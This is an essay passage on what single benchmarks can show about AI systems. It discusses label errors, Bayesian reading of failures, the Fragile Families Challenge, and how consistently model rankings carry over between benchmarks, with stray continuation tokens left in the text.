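One counterexample refutes a claim that a system works in every domain. The CASIE result alone would refute a claim that GPT-4o reliably finds the annotators' triggers in any kind of text. Good results on five other datasets wouldn't prove that claim, because the model could still do badly on a sixth. A success supports only a claim about text, event types and conditions like those in the test.

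This asymmetry is weaker for the claims developers usually make, such as "the system works in most domains." That claim can be true even if the system fails in one domain, and a single failure is about as weak as evidence about most domains as a single success.

A low score can also come from a fault in the test rather than in the model. The badly worded MMLU prompt and the rigid scoring of Gemma 2's answers, described earlier, produced low scores that mostly reflected the test. Wrong or incomplete labels have the same effect. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one. A model gets five guesses per picture. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer on a street, the guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier" count as an error, although all are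 plausible.

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the test matters. Suppose that a tester thinks it equally likely that a system has an ability or lacks it, and that a system without the ability always fails. If bad prompts and labels would make a capable system fail 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the system has the ability from 50% to

0.30 / (0.30 + 1) ≈ 23%

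If a capable system would fail a careful test only 5% of the time, then a failure lowers the probability that the system is capable to about 5%. A failure on a bad test is some evidence that the system isn't capable, but not nearly enough to settle the question.

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, suggest finding suspicious items by looking for questions that a larger model gets wrong and a smaller model from the same family gets right. Their published scores imply that this happened in about 1% of comparisons on ARC, a set of science questions, and about 12% on SIQA, a test of social reasoning. Wrong answers in the key could produce this pattern, but so could luck, so a person still has to read the items. SIQA questions have only three options, and the 11 models scored between 24% and 53%, so the smaller models probably guessed many answers correctly.

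Even a well-run test that every system fails doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds, using a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Limits in the data may partly explain the low scores, though some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data had almost 13,000 variables, about three for every family, which makes real patterns hard to find. In later interviews with 40 of the children and their families, researchers also found recording errors and missing information. One child had done better at school than predicted thanks to a strong social network outside the immediate family, which the survey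 hadn't covered. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor.

### What a single benchmark is good for

None of this makes single benchmarks useless, because many research questions are narrower than "does it work in the wild?".

One benchmark can show that something is possible. A single clear success would refute the claim that no system can detect events without labelled examples. GPT-4o's F1 of 54.9 on ACE05 would count as such a success, provided that the model had not already trained on ACE05's labels. A failure would not prove the claim, because it would show only that this system didn't succeed.

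A single dataset can also isolate the effect of one change. When Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model with and without annotation guidelines, they kept the text, labels and scoring the same, so they could attribute the difference in scores to the guidelines more safely than if they had compared two published systems. An effect found on one dataset may not occur on others, but sometimes it does. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a study of six learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet and brought similar gains on ImageNot, a dataset with different pictures, although the scores there were much lower.

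The third use is to rank systems. A user choosing between two systems may not need either one's exact score, as long as the system that does better on the benchmark also does better in use.

### How well do rankings carry over?

A system's lead over another can be easier to predict than its score. On the five datasets in the earlier calculation, the best fully trained system beat GPT-4o by 16.4, 29.1, 33.9, 37.0 and 37.2 points. The average lead is 30.7 points, and the same formula gives a prediction interval of about 4 to 57 points for a sixth dataset. Because the whole interval is above zero, a trained system would probably beat GPT-4o there too, even though GPT-4o's score could be almost anything. On CASIE, which was not among the five, the lead was 54.1 points, within the interval.

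A smaller lead can easily reverse on another benchmark. ChatGPT beat a fine-tuned classifier on ACE05 with two examples per type but lost to it on MAVEN.

The most encouraging evidence that model rankings carry over to new data comes from image classification. Models scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet but kept their order, and the ranking of 16 ImageNet models was almost the same on other image-classification datasets. Results are also good for embedding models. In an early comparison, their rankings on *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark made of synthetic library records, had correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 with their rankings on two collections of real texts. The rankings on the two real collections were even more closely correlated with each other, at 0.96 for 24 models.

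Language models' rankings are less consistent. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is easy to convert into the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders:

share of reversed pairs = (1 − τ) / 2

Qian and colleagues compared the ranking of 11 models on each of 15 benchmarks with their ranking on other benchmarks in the same broad subject, such as mathematics. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.52 and 0.79, so between 24% and 10% of model pairs switched order from one benchmark to another. The models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which should have made them fairly easy to rank.

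Averaging over many datasets helps. *STRABLE* (2026) estimates that two separate groups of 54 datasets would give different results for about 7% of pairs. It studies machine learning on tables that contain text, so event detection may need quite a different number of datasets.

Benchmarks rank models differently partly because developers prepare their models for some tasks more than others. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this distorts comparisons between models, although it isn't cheating, because the training data needn't contain any test items. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) therefore gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it. A Papernotes summary reports that the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 across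 24 benchmarks and 61 models, which means the share of reversed pairs fell from 24% to 12%. The new ranking shows which models perform best after this training. Zhang and colleagues say that direct testing remains useful for a team that will use a model without further training.

Rankings carried over much less well when the second test was a more specific task. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) ranked 23 open models on popular tests of common sense and on eight tasks that should require it, such as recognising indirect requests or working out what someone falsely believes. Models moved by six places on average between the two rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, the average move would be (23² − 1) / (3 × 23), or about 7.7 places, so the benchmarks predicted the order only a little better than chance. The top three models in each ranking also overlapped very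 little.

Correlations varied widely around the average, depending on the task. WinoGrande, one of the common-sense tests, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while some benchmarks correlated negatively with a task about implied meaning. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks predicted performance on the tasks no better than the originals did. Several tasks had 100 items or fewer, and one had only 31, so chance must have affected some of the rankings. The models were also older, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

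Evidence from conditions closer to real use is also mixed. Wang and colleagues compared system rankings through the API and the chat page, and found an average rank correlation of 0.52 over nine benchmarks. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Rankings of nearly equal systems are mostly noise, and a change of conditions can easily reorder them. This also happened in *RealSWE*, where four models were within 1.7 points of each other on the original problem descriptions. With realistic requests, one of them, MiMo V2.5 Pro, rose from fourth place to second.
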